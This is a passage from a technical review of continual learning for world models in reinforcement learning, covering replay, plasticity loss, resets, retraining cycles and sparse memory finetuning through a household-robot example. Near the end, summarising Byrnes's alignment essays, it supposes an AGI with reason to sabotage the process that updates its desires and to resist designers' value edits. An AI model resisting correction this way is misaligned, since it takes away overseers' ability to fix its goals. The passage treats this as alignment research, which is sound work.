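4. A new generator trains on a mixture of real pairs and pairs from the old generator.

The loss for the dynamics model adds the two kinds of error:

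L = E_real ‖s′ − T(s, a)‖² + λ · E_generated ‖T_old(ŝ, â) − T(ŝ, â)‖²

The second term plays the same role as the dry counter in the plate example, and λ sets its weight. But the old model's predictions are the training targets, so the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. If reward had distorted the old model to predict that tall stacks of glasses stay standing, rehearsal would pass that error on to the new model.

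The generator also gradually forgets earlier tasks, because DRAGO's algorithm gives real and generated pairs equal weight when it trains a new generator. Even if every generator copied its training data perfectly, the first task's share would halve with each new task. After ten tasks, it would be 1 in 512. With a reservoir, it would be one in ten if all the tasks were equally long. Sun and colleagues expect the generator's memory to degrade as tasks accumulate, although they saw no sign of this in their short sequences.

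DRAGO therefore also sends the agent back to look. A second policy, the reviewer, acts for as many steps as the policy that pursues the task. With α = 0.5, its reward simplifies to

r = 1 / (1 + e_old) − α / (1 + e_new)

where e_old and e_new are the errors that the old and current dynamics models make about what happens next. The reviewer earns most where the old model was accurate and the current one isn't, in other words where the agent has forgotten something. With errors of 0.1 and 4, it earns 0.81. Where both errors are 0.1 it earns 0.45, and where both are 4 it earns 0.10. So it would rather visit half-forgotten rooms than entirely new ones, and it may discover the doorways that connect them.

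Sun and colleagues tested DRAGO in a grid of four rooms with a separate task in each. An unprotected agent could predict accurately only in the room where it had just trained, while DRAGO's model stayed accurate across most of the rooms it had learned. They then gave agents 20 episodes to learn new movements with two simulated bodies, a cheetah and a walker. DRAGO did best on six of the eight tasks. The most striking result came from switching from jumping to running backwards, where DRAGO scored 332, compared with 74 for an unprotected agent and 45 for one that started from scratch. The agents were told when each task began, information a household robot wouldn't have.

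DRAGO detaches the losses of the reward head and critic to keep reward out of the dynamics model's gradients. For each new task, it discards the reward head, critic and actor, and keeps only what it has learned about the world. This is close to repeating the two-step recipe for each task.

Reward still determines what the generator can reproduce, because the generator learns only from the task policy's experience. A room that this policy never enters won't appear in the rehearsals. The reviewer's experience trains the dynamics model directly and offsets some of this bias, but collecting it takes up half the agent's time, which few owners of a dishwashing robot would accept. The published settings also include prioritised replay. In its usual form, this technique replays an experience more often when the critic's prediction for it was wrong, which would give reward some influence over the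 dynamics model's training data.

### A model that keeps totals instead of memories

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, avoid forgetting by changing how the model learns. Their world model first turns each state and action into a long list of features φ, using random weights that never change. It then predicts the change in state as a weighted sum of those features. Only the final weights W learn, and at each step the ideal choice is the one that best fits all the data so far:

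W = (Σ φφᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ Σ φyᵀ

Here y is the observed change in state, and the small term I/λ (I is the identity matrix) keeps the solution stable. This is called a follow-the-leader method because the agent always uses the weights that would have done best so far.

The formula depends on the past only through two sums, which take up a fixed amount of memory. In the plate example, after 1,000 pushes on a dry counter and one on a wet counter, the sums give the equations 1001a + b = 2006 and a + b = 6, so a = 2 and b = 4. The robot learns about wet counters from a single push and forgets nothing about dry ones. It would reach the same answer if the pushes came in any other order, and it can delete the recordings as soon as it has updated the sums.

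Solving for all the weights at every step would be slow. Liu and colleagues therefore use features that are mostly zero for any given input, and they update only the weights of the active ones. This is an approximation, so they prove a limit on how much it can cost. Regret is the model's total squared error over T steps minus that of the best fixed weights anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions,

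Regret(T) ≤ c_W c_y √( 20 (K² r² + 1) · D · (log T + 1) )

where D is the number of features, K is the number active at once, c_W and c_y limit the sizes of the weights and outputs, and r is a constant. The bound grows extremely slowly. Between one million steps and two million, it rises by about 2%, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The assumptions are more demanding than they look. One is that after t steps, the features of any possible input differ from the average features of past inputs by at most an amount proportional to 1/t. Liu and colleagues call this mild and explain that it holds when the agent explores near what it has already seen. Taken literally, it means that after many steps all inputs must have almost the same features. A robot moved to a different house would violate it. The bound also compares the model only with others that use the same fixed features,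 and all of those models might be poor.

The experiments are more persuasive. In Continual Bench, a simulated robot arm learns six tasks one after another, all in the same scene. The tasks include opening a door, pressing a button and turning off a tap. The table shows the average success rate over all six tasks at the end of training, in seven runs.

| World model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Deep network trained only on the current task | 24.9% |
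| Deep network with protection for important weights | 40.0% |
| Deep network with a random sample of 10,000 past observations | 61.8% |
| Deep network trained on all past data | 73.1% |
| Follow-the-leader model | 72.9% |

The follow-the-leader model did almost exactly as well as a deep network that kept all its data. Liu and colleagues also measured prediction error on each old task, which is better evidence about the world model than success rates. The error stayed nearly level for the follow-the-leader model but rose for the deep networks that didn't keep all their data.

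The formula for W doesn't include reward, so the model is reward-agnostic in the weak sense without any stop-gradient. The experimenters give the reward function directly to a planner, which uses the model to search for good actions. There is no actor or critic whose performance could degrade, and because the features are fixed, no head has to adapt to a changing representation. A household robot would still need a reward head, since nobody can write a formula that identifies a clean glass from camera pixels.

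Reward determines which experiences enter the totals, because the planner chooses actions to earn it and the agent has no separate drive to explore. But once an experience has been added, later ones can't displace it as they would in a buffer. Ten tries at the bedroom drawer would still count after a million steps in the kitchen, though the kitchen data would far outweigh them for features that both rooms share.

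The method is far from ready to run a household robot. The arm received 26 numbers describing the objects on the table, not images, and the model can't express uncertainty. The model's features never change, so if the glass and acrylic tumblers had the same feature values, it could never learn to distinguish them.

A world model that gives all its data equal weight also adapts slowly when the world changes. If a plate slid 2 cm in each of 10,000 pushes and the family then replaced the counter with a smoother one where it slides 5 cm, the robot would predict 2.03 cm after another 100 pushes, unless its features distinguished the two counters. Gradually reducing the weight of old data would let the model adapt, but would also make it start forgetting again.

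### Whether unrewarded knowledge goes first

A working robot's replay buffer holds less data about things that don't affect its reward, and any reward gradients that reach the encoder do nothing to preserve knowledge of them. The robot will therefore probably forget these things sooner than things that do affect its reward. Random replay should slow the forgetting but not remove this bias, because it samples experiences in the same proportions as the robot collected them.

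None of these five papers measures whether this happens. Kessler and colleagues and Alyahya and colleagues report how well agents perform rewarded tasks, and Nijjer's measurements all concern what those tasks require. Sun and colleagues come closer, since they mapped prediction accuracy over the whole grid, including squares the agent had no need to visit. Liu and colleagues measured error over every object on the table. But neither group separated the squares or objects that mattered for reward from those that didn't.

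A direct test would need two facts that are equally common and equally easy to predict, only one of which affects reward. The robot's first kitchen might have two lights, one that comes on shortly before the dishwasher finishes and another shortly before the fridge hums. Only the dishwasher has anything to do with clean glasses. After the robot had worked in a second kitchen for some months, researchers would check how well its world model still predicted each event.

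They would repeat the test with reward gradients blocked, and again with the robot following a fixed routine instead of choosing its own actions. If the model retained the dishwasher light longer than the other only when gradients could flow, the difference would come from the gradients. If it did so only when the robot chose its own actions, the difference would come from the data those actions produced.

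## Why a long-trained world model may stop learning

Replay keeps old homes in the robot's training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can still learn a new one. Networks that train for a long time often become less able to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a robot learns its tenth home but no longer remembers its first. A robot that has lost plasticity may remember nine homes perfectly and still learn little about the tenth, however long it works there.

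If learning from reward causes most of the encoder's loss of ability to learn, the stop-gradient that keeps reward out of the encoder should also help it keep learning. If long training of any kind causes the loss, even a world model perfectly isolated from reward will need another remedy, and most remedies change the latent state that the reward head takes as input.

### How far learning can decline

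Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, designed a test in which remembering old tasks doesn't help. They trained a network to tell apart two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks drawn from 1,000 classes. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

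In a second test, the researchers added new classes five at a time until the network had to distinguish 100. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the researchers kept training the network on the old classes too.

The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the floor's friction every two million steps, the ant walked well at the first friction level and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A robot might therefore lose plasticity even if it stays in the same house, because changes in its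 own behaviour keep changing the data it learns from.

### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several causes, each with its own measure.

| Change | How it could slow learning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Units become inactive | A unit that always outputs zero gets no gradient, so its weights stop changing | A unit's average activity divided by the average for its layer |
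| Units become alike | Duplicate units add no new information | Effective rank of the features |
| Weights grow | Each update changes the weights by a smaller proportion | Average size of the weights |
| Gradients weaken | Each update is smaller | Size of the gradient |
| The loss curves in fewer directions | The network has fewer independent ways to respond to new errors | Rank of the matrix of second derivatives |

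The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where the pₖ are the features' singular values (the strengths of their independent directions) divided by their sum. Four equally strong directions give a rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 97% and the others have 1% each, the rank is about 1.2, so four units provide little more than one independent direction. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) show in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* how gradient descent can become trapped in such a state. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary training never separates them.

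Growing weights do the most harm in networks that normalise the signals between layers. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that multiplying all the weights of such a network by 10 leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient a tenth as large. Each update is then a hundredth as large relative to the weights.

No single cause explains all the evidence. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that the loss of plasticity is closely linked to changes in the curvature of the loss landscape, and that it often occurs without saturated units.

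The most direct test is to copy the network, train the copy on something new for a fixed number of steps, and see how far its loss falls. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used this test to check the indirect measures. They trained language models on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy.

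None of the indirect measures recorded consistently matched the results. Of the three models examined most closely, the one with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, yet its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, even as the model got worse at learning.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have features of almost full rank and still be unable to learn. In one construction, a network with 100 possible inputs has features of effective rank 98 but gives identical features to the only two inputs the new task requires it to tell apart. The network's output weights are zero, so no gradient reaches the layer that could separate those two inputs. The household robot would be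 in much the same position if its encoder represented everything else in the kitchen in rich detail but gave the glass and acrylic tumblers the same features.

One proposed measure, optimization readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability across batches of data. It predicted more accurately than earlier measures which saved versions of a network would learn best. But it requires examples of the new task, so the robot's engineers could calculate it for a new home only after the robot had arrived.

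### New evidence in a growing buffer

Learning can also slow down because of how an agent stores its data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyse an agent that trains on all its past episodes equally. Suppose it has fitted the first k − 1 episodes as well as it can, so their combined gradient is zero. When episode k arrives, the gradient becomes

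(1/k) × (gradient on the newest episode) + (effect of changed targets)

The robot's thousandth evening therefore starts with a thousandth of the influence it would have on its own. The second term arises in the critic, whose targets change as the critic learns.

The first term would affect a world model too, even without reward. The second affects only some of its losses. A stored image of the kitchen never changes, so the decoder's target is fixed. But the dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's codes, which change while the encoder is learning, so its targets can move even in a purely predictive model.

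Wu and colleagues' remedy, sample weight decay, replays recent experience more often. An experience of a given age gets the weight

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

If T is 1,000 evenings, the robot replays an evening from 500 days ago half as often as tonight's. The method improved several agents on simulated movement tasks and Atari games. But it counteracts the random storage that protects against forgetting old homes, so engineers would have to decide how much of each they want.

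Some of this slowness is reasonable, since one strange evening shouldn't outweigh 999 ordinary ones. It also differs from the damage that Dohare and colleagues found. A network that learns slowly only because its new data is diluted should learn normally if engineers train it on that data alone, but a network with many inactive units may not.

### Whether learning from reward does the damage

The critic is a plausible cause of this problem. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that earns nothing has a total discounted reward of 0, and one that earns one point per step has a total of 100. The critic's targets may therefore rise from 0 to 100 as the robot improves, while the brightness of a pixel, which a world model might predict, stays between 0 and 1. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies this growth in the targets as a possible obstacle to training.

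The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an objection from Elsayed and Mahmood, who argue that a network can in theory adjust to changing targets by updating only its output layer, so changing targets have more to do with forgetting than with plasticity.

Critics can also become unstable. Suppose raising the estimate for one scene by 1 point raises the estimate for the next scene by 1.05, because the network treats the two alike. The target for the first scene then rises by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds of updates, the original error is about 48 times as large, even though the robot has earned no extra reward.

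Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, saw agents lose plasticity when they added noise to the sensors. They measured plasticity as the fraction of a new loss that a copy of the critic could remove in a fixed number of steps. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, the critic also showed a catastrophic loss of plasticity in most of the failed trials. With the noisiest sensors, the ordinary agent's value estimates grew out of control and the agent never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that stable value learning mattered more in these noisy settings than preventing the agent from overfitting its early experience.

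The pattern varied between tasks. Value estimates didn't diverge in the same way when a humanoid learned to walk, and on the easiest task, noise left the critics more plastic on average. The agents received numerical sensor readings and had no world model, so the study doesn't show whether an unstable critic would damage an image encoder.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) come closer to that question in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that learned from images and whose encoder trained only on the critic's loss. When they randomly altered the images during training, the share of active units in the critic stayed close to that of a new network. Without the alterations, that share fell and the agent learned much less. The shares in the encoder and the actor followed similar trends with or without the alterations. Altering the images also greatly improved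 learning with a frozen encoder pretrained on photographs, so the main problem wasn't in the encoder.

Reward can also damage the actor. PPO often picks an action by adding random noise, with standard deviation σ, to a preferred action, and σ tends to shrink during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions the actor's gradient grows roughly as 1/σ and the largest curvature of its loss as 1/σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 would make the gradient about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large, so a previously safe step size could overshoot. In a Dreamer agent this damage should stay in the actor, because the actor's loss doesn't train the world model.

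But networks can lose plasticity without any reward. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models only to predict the next token, and all eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Three smaller models did so even when the researchers mixed the languages evenly throughout training. The 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than at its first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Changing data may have sped up the loss, but the loss also happened without it.

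The decline was much milder than the ant's collapse. By the researchers' measure, the largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it started to get worse. They estimate that the decline starts after T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83 blocks of five billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size would therefore let it train on a little under 80% more tokens before the decline starts. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model they trained was a third that size.

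### World models that learn too much from early data

Primacy bias is a related problem, in which an agent overfits its early experience and then learns poorly from later experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses it by periodically resetting the last few layers of the agent's network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. On Atari games, these resets raised the average score of one agent, which had no world model, from 0.38 to 0.48, counting only the middle half of its results.

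Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tested resets in MBPO, which trains its actor and critic on experience generated by a world model. On a simulated hopping robot task, resetting the actor and critic made performance worse. Training them more often helped until the rate reached 80 updates per step. Training the world model more often hurt performance much sooner, at five times its usual rate, or just one update every 50 steps. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the actor and critic are harder to overfit because they learn from plentiful, slightly noisy imagined data, while the world model has only limited real data.

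The researchers then reset the last two hidden layers of each network in the world model every 20,000 steps. With the world model training at ten times its usual rate, the resets improved performance on three of four tasks. Late in training, the reset models also predicted more accurately, both on the stored data and on data from a skilled agent trained separately.

The critic's gradient never reaches MBPO's world model, so moving value targets can't have damaged it directly. Reward still influenced the model's training data, because the improving policy kept visiting new states. The experiments also produced the problem by training heavily on a small amount of data, and a model trained over several years may not face those conditions.

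Their results for DreamerV2 are much weaker. They reset only the small network that predicts the next code, never the encoder. The average score over 20 tasks rose from 765 to 786, with widely overlapping margins of error.

Primacy bias is a concern for the two-step recipe because the reward-free stage gives the robot a lot of early experience. After weeks of training in laboratory kitchens, its world model might adapt poorly to real ones. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) offers some reassurance. Small models learned a task much less well if they had first trained on unsuitable data, but this disadvantage shrank sharply with model size.

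The evidence therefore supports only a limited claim for the stop-gradient. It keeps unstable value estimates from changing the encoder, which should help if those estimates would have damaged it. But none of these studies compares an encoder that receives reward gradients with one that doesn't. Ma and colleagues found the main problem in the critic even when the encoder was trained only on the critic's loss, so the stop-gradient may prevent less damage than one would expect. The language-model results also show that training on prediction alone can eventually make a network less able to learn.

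A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two copies of the robot's encoder on the same recorded images, one with prediction alone and the other with prediction and reward gradients, then measure how quickly each learns an unfamiliar home.

### What the remedies do to the reward head

Any remedy that changes the encoder can also change the code that the reward head has learned to read.

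| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on the reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the encoder's last layers | Replaces them with random weights | Its predictions become meaningless until it retrains |
| Resetting the network that predicts the next code | Erases learned predictions but keeps the encoder | It can still read real scenes, but imagined ones are wrong until the model relearns |
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces little-used units one at a time | Its prediction can jump when it loses a unit it relied on |
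| Regularisation towards the initial weights | Pulls every weight back slightly at each step | It has to follow a slow drift |
| Normalise-and-project | Rescales each layer's weights to their original size | Little or none if normalisation cancels the change of scale |
| Plasticity injection | Adds a new trainable layer and subtracts a frozen copy of it | None at first, since the two cancel |

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides standard versions of several of these methods so that researchers can compare them. A reward head that keeps training can usually adapt to a changed code, but a frozen one can't.

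Resets can make a world model less reward-agnostic, because a reset network relearns from whatever is in the replay buffer. If the robot no longer has its laboratory recordings, it will rebuild its world model from data it collected while pursuing reward. The new model can then be reward-agnostic only in the weak sense, even if the original was reward-agnostic in the strict sense and every reward gradient is blocked. Designers who plan to use resets should therefore keep a good sample of the reward-free data.

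Continual backpropagation is the method that Dohare and colleagues developed. It trains the network as usual but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and each w is one of its outgoing weights. From time to time the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while. In the test with 100 image classes, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, the method also kept the ant walking.

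In a household robot, the score could become another way for reward to influence the world model. Suppose a unit has an average output of 0.5, weights into the dynamics model that add up to 0.02, and a weight of 2 into the reward head. Its score is 0.01 if the engineers count only the dynamics model and 1.01 if they also count the reward head. If they count the reward head, reward affects which units survive, even though a stop-gradient blocks the reward head's training signal. If they don't, the method may replace the unit, and the reward head loses a feature that contributed an average of 1 to its prediction. A designer who wants to keep reward out of the world model should accept that loss and retrain the head.

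The score also depends mostly on recent updates. If a unit responds only to stairs and the robot spends 1,000 updates without seeing any, the unit's score shrinks to about 0.004% of its original value. The method could then discard what the robot knew about stairs. Replaying old scenes with stairs would keep the score up.

Regularising towards the initial weights requires choosing which weights count as initial. The random weights from before the reward-free stage may be the most plastic, but pulling towards them works against what the model has learned. Pulling towards the weights from the end of that stage would preserve the model's knowledge and keep the code stable for the reward head, but those weights may already have lost some plasticity. A simpler penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, helped the ant but made its weights so small that it couldn't commit to good behaviour.

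Normalisation seems to disturb the reward head least, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that it increased the loss of plasticity in their tests. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that it helped keep value estimates from diverging, but that under sensor noise, resets worked better without it. A newer method, from *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), shifts each unit's input to control how often the unit is active. Those shifts would change the latent state too, so the reward head would again have to adapt.

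### What freezing preserves

Freezing the encoder prevents further damage to it but also stops it from learning anything new. The parts that keep training remain at risk. Ma and colleagues' agent still learned poorly with a frozen encoder unless they altered its images, and a dynamics model that trains for years behind a frozen encoder could lose plasticity like any other network.

Freezing the encoder does preserve whatever ability to learn it has at that moment, which matters if the engineers expect to unfreeze it later. The language models became better at learning Vietnamese before they became worse, and the larger ones took longer to reach that point. Engineers could look for a similar point during the reward-free stage by regularly copying the encoder and training each copy on an unfamiliar kitchen. They could then freeze the original when newer copies start to learn more slowly.

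## Separate schedules for learning about the world and learning from reward

Engineers who freeze a robot's encoder could unfreeze it once a month, train it on prediction alone while the robot is switched off, and freeze it again before the robot goes back to work. The world model then changes only when no reward loss is running. Engineers can also divide learning between a fast memory and a slow main model, or end reward learning while the world model keeps learning.

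### Repeating the reward-free stage

For the household robot, a monthly cycle could work like this:

1. The robot works for a month with its world model frozen, and records what it observes, does and earns.
2. The engineers retrain the encoder and dynamics model on a mixture of the new recordings and the original laboratory ones, using only prediction losses.
3. They freeze the new world model, run the recordings through it and fit a reward head to the recorded rewards.
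4. They train the critic and actor on imagined experience inside the new model, test the result and install it on the robot.

The heads learn from a code that stays the same all month, so they can keep training on reward while the robot works, and only learning about the world has to pause.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a similar prediction stage for language-model agents, before any training on task success. The agent acts in its environment, then trains to predict the state that followed each action, earning a reward when its prediction is close enough to the real state. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward measures accuracy, so it doesn't favour optimistic predictions. The method also removes some of the examples that the model already predicts easily. The stage happens only once, but engineers could repeat it with new recordings.

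The robot's new recordings still come from rewarded work, so the retrained model is reward-agnostic only in the weak sense. Repeating the cycle can narrow the data. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, repeatedly collects recordings under human supervision, annotates them and retrains. It reports that the recordings cover increasingly complex and successful behaviour as the policy improves. This helps the policy, but a robot that no longer drops glasses also stops recording how they fall. *GigaBrain-0.5M* trains its world model on the original data as well as the new, which should help preserve such knowledge.

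Suppose the household robot's engineers have 1,000 hours of laboratory recordings and add 100 hours of new recordings each month. If they weight every hour equally, the laboratory recordings fall from 91% of the data after the first month to 22% after three years. The engineers could hold that share at half, but the old recordings contain nothing about the present home, so the robot would still need to explore sometimes.

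Retraining from scratch every month would mean processing 102,600 hours of recordings over three years. Updating the existing model on 100 hours a month would mean processing 3,600, about a twenty-eighth as much. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) explains how to include old data without increasing the total. In its example, a model that has trained on 100 billion tokens next trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones, instead of 100 billion new ones. The robot could similarly train each month on 95 hours of new recordings and 5 hours of old ones. But 5 per cent may be too little to prevent forgetting, and each additional hour of old recordings would replace an hour of new ones. Updating the same network for years could also reduce its plasticity, or ability to keep learning, which retraining from scratch would avoid.

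The robot acts on an outdated model between updates. If the family buys an unfamiliar kind of glass on a random day of a 30-day cycle, and retraining and testing take two days, the robot will wait 17 days on average for a world model that accounts for it. Until then, it records each breakage without learning what caused it. Retraining can also introduce new errors, because the actor has trained in a model that it hasn't yet tested against reality. The robot can't correct these errors, as Chen and colleagues saw active agents do, until the next cycle.

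*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that training an agent and then freezing it only delays the problem of continual learning. Many deployed systems still receive a usable reward, such as whether a programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggestion. In the monthly cycle, the robot's heads can use this kind of reward immediately, so the objection applies mainly to its world model.

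Engineers can shorten the wait by retraining as soon as the model starts to fail. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes an agent, built on DreamerV3, that starts finetuning automatically when its world model's prediction errors indicate an unfamiliar situation. Domberg and Schildbach tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot and a real model vehicle, among other systems. Reward doesn't start the finetuning, but they monitor the agent's progress partly by its task performance. If that measure determines when finetuning ends, reward affects how long the world model trains. Designers who want to prevent this could rely on prediction error alone.

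### Learning fast in a small memory

Brains seem to avoid a long wait by learning at two speeds. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, and the cortex learns from them gradually as the hippocampus replays them, much of it during sleep. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes how the sleeping brain shuts off movement and sensory input while it replays recent experience at high speed, sometimes in new combinations.

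A robot could follow the same schedule every day. If it found that the blue mug has a loose handle, it would save a note in a small memory that the dynamics model reads before each prediction. At night the main model would train on the day's notes mixed with older recordings, and the robot could then delete the notes. The robot would handle the mug correctly within minutes of finding the loose handle, and the main model would still change slowly.

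Reward could influence the main model again through the choice of what to replay. Dupoux and colleagues note that rodents replay recent routes when they pause, for instance after receiving a reward. A robot that favoured rewarded experiences in replay would bias its main model towards glasses, so it should replay its notes at random.

Some language-model researchers confine new learning to a small part of the main model itself. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model has 1.3 billion parameters in its basic form and reads only a few of the slots for each token. To decide which slots a batch of new text should change, they scored each slot i by

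score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) · log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is how often the new batch reads the slot, B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, and b(i) is how many of those batches read the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. Suppose the new batch reads two slots equally often, but 999 background batches read the first and only 9 read the second. The second slot then scores about 4,600 times as high as the first. A stop-gradient blocks updates to all but the highest-scoring slots, of which there were 500 in the researchers' first test.

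In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, such as the name of the cat in the sitcom Rising Damp. The researchers measured how far its score had fallen on a separate set of questions. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

| What the researchers trained | Fall in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| Small matrices added to the existing layers (LoRA) | 71% |
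| The selected memory slots | 11% |

Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the memory method also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. The slots had to be chosen carefully, because the model still forgot catastrophically when the researchers updated every slot it had read while processing the new text.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. Training all the weights made the model worse at mathematics problems, while sparse updates preserved more of its abilities. For choosing slots, the rule above worked better with one set of training questions, and a rule that favoured slots with unexpectedly high use worked better with another.

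Both studies tested factual questions. A change in how a heavy pan moves would affect many of a robot's predictions at once, so it may be harder to store in a few hundred slots than a single fact, such as a cat's name.

The background sample also determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues used the training questions as the background instead of ordinary text, the model forgot significantly more. A robot's engineers should therefore use the broad recordings from the reward-free stage. If they used last month's kitchen recordings instead, the slots that store knowledge about stairs would appear almost unused, and an update that read those slots could overwrite them.

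The fast part can also store what an agent learns from reward. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning while a second process repeatedly rewrote their prompts. The prompts stored some of what the models learned about each task, which left less for the weights to learn. At the same reward, the models' outputs stayed closer to the original model's than under ordinary reinforcement learning, with up to 70% less KL divergence. The models also remained better at learning new tasks. When training switched from fact-checking to predicting the output of computer programs, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 18.5% to at most 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

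Reward still trains the slow weights in this method, so splitting learning into fast and slow parts doesn't by itself separate learning about the world from learning from reward. A stricter version would train the slow weights on prediction and let reward change only the prompts. That version would probably perform somewhat worse, since rewriting the prompts alone reached a lower maximum performance than the combined method.

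### Setting a value once and then stopping

Designers could instead let reward learning end. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes extends his distinction between facts and desires to two learning algorithms. One updates a brain-like AGI's world model, and the other updates its desires. He thinks the first has to keep running, but that designers might be able to stop or limit the second.

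An earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares the second algorithm to a demon that edits the agent's desires to match its reward. If the agent values an outcome at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. It works by rules of thumb because it doesn't understand what the desires mean. By default, the agent would have reason to sabotage the demon to protect its current desires.

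In what Byrnes calls his "plan for mediocre alignment", people edit the desires once and then remove the demon, or at least restrict it:

1. Train the AGI until its world model contains a concept such as "human flourishing". Byrnes suggests that the first stage of this training could be purely self-supervised.
2. Find the concept inside the network, for instance by recording which neurons become active when someone in a video says the words. Then use other interpretability methods to check that these neurons really represent it.
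3. Edit the critic to give the concept a very high value, and perhaps set all other values to zero.
4. Stop updating desires, or limit the updates so that the chosen value never fades and no other becomes comparably strong. The world model keeps learning.

The critic then judges a plan roughly by a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. A household robot that valued only "clean glass" would favour plans in which clean glasses featured prominently, without needing any further reward. If the first stage is self-supervised, this is the two-step recipe, except that a single edit replaces continuing reward.

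Byrnes thinks such an AGI wouldn't deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, and the plan would do nothing for actual people. He is less sure about the timing. Designers can edit the value the AGI assigns to human flourishing only after it understands the concept, but they must do so before it is both able and willing to resist. He hopes there will be time between those two points. He also admits that the designers might pick the wrong concept, such as "someone saying the words human flourishing".

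An AGI that valued only human flourishing might also neglect to recharge its battery. Byrnes answers that recharging would still appeal to it as part of a plan for human flourishing, although real agents probably need to value some useful habits directly. He would let the AGI learn to value those habits because they serve human flourishing. He concedes that it could then come to prefer the habits to flourishing itself, but he expects a means to gain less value than the end it serves.

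If reward learning ends completely, no reward gradient can reach the world model. But the fixed value still directs what the agent does, so a robot that values clean glasses will keep collecting data in the kitchen, much as it did when it was earning points.

### When the valued concept changes

Continuing updates to the world model create a harder problem. Suppose the designers fix the value of "clean glass" when the robot has seen only glasses that are spotless or greasy. A year later it learns that a spotless glass can carry a harmful residue. Its old concept splits into "looks clean" and "safe to drink from", and the designers never said which they meant. If the robot were still learning from reward, the family's reaction could settle the question. Without that learning, the outcome depends on how the robot's software happens to divide the old value between the new concepts.

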